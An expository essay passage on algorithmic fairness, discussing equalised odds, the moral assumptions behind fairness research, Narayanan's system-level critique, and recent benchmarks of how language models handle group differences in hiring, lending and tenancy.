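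Courts can end the regress because someone with authority sees the hard case and hears arguments about it, which a model that screens applications does not do. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) quotes Alkhatib and Bernstein on this difference. A caseworker who meets an unusual case uses it to refine their understanding of the policy, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned in training, sometimes with misplaced confidence. The policy then stays the same until a person reviews the decision.

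People who must follow rules rigidly can have the same difficulty. A Facebook moderator saw a photograph of a white family with a Black child and no animal, captioned to say that every home needs a pet. She could not persuade her manager to remove the post, apparently because no rule covered an insult that depended on the picture and the caption together. The telecoms company in the hiring example could reduce this risk by sending unusual applications to a recruiter who is allowed to question the specification.

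The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that administrators cannot say in the abstract how much they value speed compared with accuracy, because the answer depends on how much of one they would have to give up for the other. In his view, they discover their priorities by choosing between particular policies. Narayanan concludes that people may have to deliberate about values while they build and evaluate a model, not beforehand.

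Before the first test, an author can ask reviewers to compare invented models. One model might forward 70% of fit applicants in both groups, and another 80% of fit men and 74% of fit women. Both groups do better under the second model, and reviewers who prefer it may discover that they care less about strict equality than they had thought. The company can then still follow the advice to set the tolerance before it tests the real model.

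### Different situations with the same statistics

Data cannot replace this kind of judgement. For example, Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations that no test of error rates or calibration can tell apart. Both have two equally large groups, labelled A = 1 and A = −1. The outcome Y is 1 if good and −1 if bad, and 88% of the first group and 12% of the second have a good outcome.

Suppose the first situation is car insurance, where a good outcome means having no accident. The insurer knows which language each driver speaks at home, which reveals the driver's group exactly (X₁ = A). It also has each driver's record, which equals the outcome plus random noise (X₂ = Y + noise). The most accurate score is X₁ + X₂. Two drivers from different groups who both have a record of 0 therefore score 1 and −1, which correspond to 88% and 12% chances of a good outcome. The whole difference comes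 from the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling.

The second situation is lending. The groups differ in wealth, X₃, and a person's chance of repaying depends only on their wealth:

P(Y = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−2X₃))

The most accurate score is wealth, so equally wealthy applicants get the same score regardless of group. Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that X₃ has exactly the same statistical relationship to outcomes and groups as X₁ + X₂ in the first situation.

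| | Insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | Language plus driving record | Wealth |
| Does it satisfy equalised odds? | No | No |
| Best score that does | Driving record alone | Wealth minus A |
| Effect of the correction | Drivers with the same record get the same score | Applicants with the same wealth get scores 2 points apart |

Equalised odds removes the profiling in insurance, but in lending it requires the bank to treat equally wealthy people differently, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a sort of affirmative action. Giving an auditor the features as well as the statistics does not help much, because one data set could contain all three features, with X₃ = X₁ + X₂, and fit either explanation.

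This is a good reason to write an extended specification, where an author could list wealth as an acceptable cause and reject language. Evidence from outside the data can support part of that choice. For example, a trial that gave cash grants to randomly chosen borrowers could test whether wealth itself makes people more likely to repay, but no trial can establish whether wealth is an acceptable cause when past discrimination made one group poorer.

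Hardt and colleagues accept these limits. They regard a violation of equalised odds as a reason to look more closely, but they do not take either violating or satisfying it as proof of whether a system is fair. If an organisation publishes only its error rates, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it is more like the insurer or the bank.

### Explicit assumptions can be wrong

A stated reason for letting wealth count in lending decisions can still be a bad one. Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, examines fairness research whose mathematics is sound but whose moral assumptions, once spelled out, lead to unclear or contradictory conclusions.

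One of Cooper's two main examples is a study that asked people which mathematical definition best matched their idea of fairness in a given setting. The researchers called their work descriptive, but they also argued that the most appropriate definition is the one that reflects people's ideas. That argument assumes that people are good judges of fairness and that they broadly agree about it. The American dispute over affirmative action counts against the second assumption, since some people see the policy as a remedy for unfairness and others see it as unfair.

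The other example is a proposal to make a model both fairer and more accurate by collecting more data only about the disadvantaged group. The proposal treats data collection as harmless. Cooper objects that disadvantaged groups in the United States already face more surveillance than others, so the remedy adds to that surveillance in order to make the model less unfair to them.

Suppose a lender asks 1,000 minority applicants for extra personal data, and this reduces the number it wrongly rejects from 100 to 60. The request helps 40 people and intrudes on 1,000, so it does more good than harm only if a wrongful rejection is more than 25 times as bad as the intrusion. This calculation assumes that the intrusion is equally bad for everyone. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) points out that transgender people, for instance, risk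 much more than others by disclosing their gender identity.

Cooper calls this work preliminary, and two examples cannot establish how common such problems are. Cooper and Abrams write that researchers studying the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy often ignore the possibility that past discrimination has distorted the recorded outcomes, or acknowledge it and then measure accuracy against those outcomes anyway. Suppose a bank's records wrongly label 50 Black applicants as people who would default. A model that approves all 50 is right each time, but measured against the records, it makes 50 errors. A researcher might then report that fairness reduced accuracy, although the model made fewer real mistakes.

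Cooper and Abrams want researchers to state moral assumptions as carefully as mathematical ones, but they do not think this is "a sufficient solution on its own". An employer could write that women should get fewer interviews because they leave sooner, which would be explicit but still unjust. Cooper and Abrams worry that expressing fairness as an optimisation problem gives it the authority of science, and a table of numbered tolerances could similarly make the employer's view look respectable.

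Stating an assumption makes it easier to attack. Cooper had to work out the data-collection proposal's assumptions about surveillance before disputing them, whereas a critic of an extended specification can begin with the relevant entry. Cooper and Abrams also recommend changing each moral assumption slightly to see whether the conclusion still holds, a test they borrow from the economist Edward Leamer, who distrusted any inference that a minor change in assumptions could reverse. The lender could publish the figure of 25, so that a reader who thinks the intrusion is a tenth as bad as a wrongful rejection would know to oppose the plan. The test shows how much depends on an assumption, but a conclusion can hold under every variation the author tries because all of them share the same prejudice.

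### Constraining the wrong thing

A fairness constraint concerns how a model distributes its decisions or mistakes. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, thinks this is usually the wrong thing to study. He argues that an algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so treating fairness as a property of the algorithm is effectively a category error. He would instead assess the whole system, including the institution, the staff who act on the scores, the people they decide about and the surrounding society.

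Kentucky's use of risk assessment in bail decisions shows that a tool's effects can depend on how judges respond to it. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, but research that Narayanan cites found that this was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within each county, the two groups saw similar increases in release.

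Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. The release rate rises by 20 percentage points in the rural county and 5 in the urban county, for defendants of both races. Across the two counties combined, the rate rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 for Black defendants. Someone who tested only the tool's error rates would miss this difference.

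Narayanan also asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Detaining people for crimes they might commit is controversial in itself, partly because it fails to treat them as responsible agents. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded from the answers that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. If they are right, detaining people on the basis of these tools is unjustified even when a court equalises false positive rates.

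In hiring, the deeper problem may be that a tool does not work. Journalists found that Retorio, which analyses video interviews, scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf or glasses. Narayanan knows of no vendor of such tools that has allowed an independent audit of whether its predictions are valid, although many advertise that they have passed bias audits. He calls making a tool fair "a bandage for a bandage" if the tool is itself a bandage on a broken hiring process.

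The same criticism applies to the hiring specification. A program that forwards a random 70% of applicants would forward about the same share of fit women and fit men, so it would satisfy the formula while ignoring everything that makes someone a good technician. The specification also gives rejected applicants no right to an explanation or an appeal, and Narayanan regards the lack of such protections as a main cause of harm from automated decisions. An author can fix both omissions by adding entries for usefulness and for appeals.

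Patterns across many employers are harder to include in a specification. According to Narayanan, firms mostly use automated personality tests for lower-paid work, such as retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely for the psychologists and engineers who build the tests. A specification for one job cannot show this pattern.

Political philosophers distinguish ideal theory, which describes a just society, from non-ideal theory, which asks what to do in an unjust one. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-Ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argue that much fairness research resembles a naive use of ideal theory. Such research takes an equality we might expect in a just world and tries to impose it on this one. This neglects how the existing inequality arose, who is responsible for correcting it and how the correction would affect people.

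An extended specification covers the causes and consequences of a disparity, but not the responsibility for correcting it. In 2016, journalists found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen these areas for cost and efficiency. Narayanan suspects that the choice reflected segregation and differences in income. Someone writing a specification could accept that explanation and still not know how far a retailer should make up for centuries of injustice. Narayanan thinks that this question belongs to democratic politics, and that people will resist a criterion they find unacceptable no matter how well philosophers defend it.

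He does regard fairness metrics as diagnostics that can reveal discrimination in the wider system, but thinks they "should never be treated as constraints to be satisfied". He also credits public scrutiny of biased algorithms with some successes, such as Amazon scrapping a gender-biased résumé screener. He concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, argue that researchers underrate well-defined fairness measures, because small biases can grow when people and AI systems learn from each other, and nobody can correct a bias that a crude measure misses. They also want fairness research to draw on law, politics and philosophy, so they differ from Narayanan partly in emphasis.

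A stronger case for constraints is that they can change an institution's incentives. Hardt and colleagues calculated a lender's profit under different rules, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, the lender earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others. The lender earned 92.8% under equal opportunity, 80.2% under equalised odds and 69.8% under statistical parity.

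With a single cut-off, the lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group it assesses badly. Under equal opportunity, bad predictions cost the lender money, and the lender is the one who can pay for better data. A diagnostic the lender is free to ignore creates no such pressure. The figures come from a calculation, however, and do not show how a real lender would respond.

Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check supports both sides. Measuring bias helped stop a flawed model, but the welfare clients who objected to the whole scheme had no power to stop it. An author who takes Narayanan's objection seriously could first require the organisation to justify making this kind of prediction at all, then keep the constraint as a condition for using the model.

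### Models without a fixed context

An extended specification also needs a definite decision to describe, but a general-purpose language model might draft a job advertisement, compare two tenants and explain asylum law within an hour. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that developers cannot make a general-purpose model fair across many contexts, because different populations and uses have different requirements.

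The same paper warns that combining fair components does not guarantee a fair system. Suppose a résumé screener and an interview scorer each approve half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, and an applicant needs both approvals. If the two tools approve the same men but their judgements of qualified women are independent, 50% of the qualified men get through and only 25% of the qualified women do.

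In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can recognise what a context requires. They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions, four about facts and four about values. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, for example by allowing a synagogue to restrict its search for an executive director by religion. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike.

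The first score, difference awareness, measures how often the model picks the right group on questions that call for a distinction. The second, contextual awareness, falls when the model distinguishes between groups where it should not. Suppose a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the other questions. It scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75, for contextual awareness.

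Two of the ten models, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on these. A model that ignores group membership can do well on 32 of the 37 older tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed. Instructions to avoid bias usually lowered difference awareness. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation could change its answer to "neither" after such an instruction. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but reduced contextual awareness.

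More recent models have similar difficulties. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

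The result fits their explanation, but the first step also raises the possibility that different treatment is right, which could increase this score without improving the model's judgement. Correcting the model's answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer. For GPT-5.6 Luna and another large model, GLM-5.1, one of the most effective methods was to show a pair of contrasting examples from the same question set, which in effect reveals what the context requires.

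Scores also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) reports GPT-5.5's results under 22 combinations of prompts. These are its lowest and highest scores for difference awareness on the four sets about values:

| Question | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Which stereotyped assumption would do more harm? | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Which offensive phrase is more harmful? | 0.26 | 0.55 |
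| Which group's representation in an occupation needs more effort? | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Who should avoid wearing an item of cultural significance? | 0.47 | 0.61 |

*Contextual StereoSet* (2026) tested 13 models and found that details such as the place, the year and the observer can also change a model's answers. The effects appeared in exploratory hiring and lending scenarios as well as in laboratory questions.

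In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish between describing discrimination and practising it. They wrote 697 scenarios, each about two equally qualified people, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group. They asked six models who was likely to get the better outcome and, separately, who should get it. A model that makes this distinction might predict discrimination when asked the first question and recommend equal treatment when asked the second.

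When asked what should happen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave equal verdicts 55 percentage points more often, and Claude Opus 4.6 52 points more often. GPT-5.5 gave them 14 points less often, largely because some scenarios included an instruction to select one candidate. Without that instruction, it gave them 2 points more often. In a simplified version of the test, removing one word could change a model's result by up to 46 points.

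These tests contain value assumptions of their own. Bhargava and colleagues' standard is that equally qualified candidates should be treated alike, although they acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the marginalised candidate. In one of Wang and colleagues' sets, the correct answer supports extra effort to recruit Black management analysts, so an opponent of affirmative action would score low on it. The two standards can be consistent, since one concerns a choice between individuals and the other a recruitment policy. But a high score on either means only that a model agrees with the question writers' moral views. Wang and colleagues therefore advise users to choose the sets that suit their purpose and not to average across them.

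A company that uses a language model for one job can supply the missing context by putting the relevant entries of its specification into the prompt. It could then test that exact prompt on applicants like its own, because a small change of wording might alter the results.

A test should also vary the order of the candidates. When Bhargava and colleagues made the models choose between identical candidates, all six favoured whoever came first. Suppose a model chooses the first candidate 70% of the time when a man is listed first and 80% of the time when a woman is. A test that always lists the man first would suggest a strong bias towards men, but averaged over both orders, the model chooses the man only 45% of the time.

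None of this helps a landlord who asks a chatbot which of two tenants to accept. Nobody has written down what justifies preferring one tenant, which differences between them may count, or who is responsible for the decision. The chatbot could ask about these points or state the assumptions behind its advice, but the landlord may have no reason to check those assumptions, and the rejected tenant will probably never see them.
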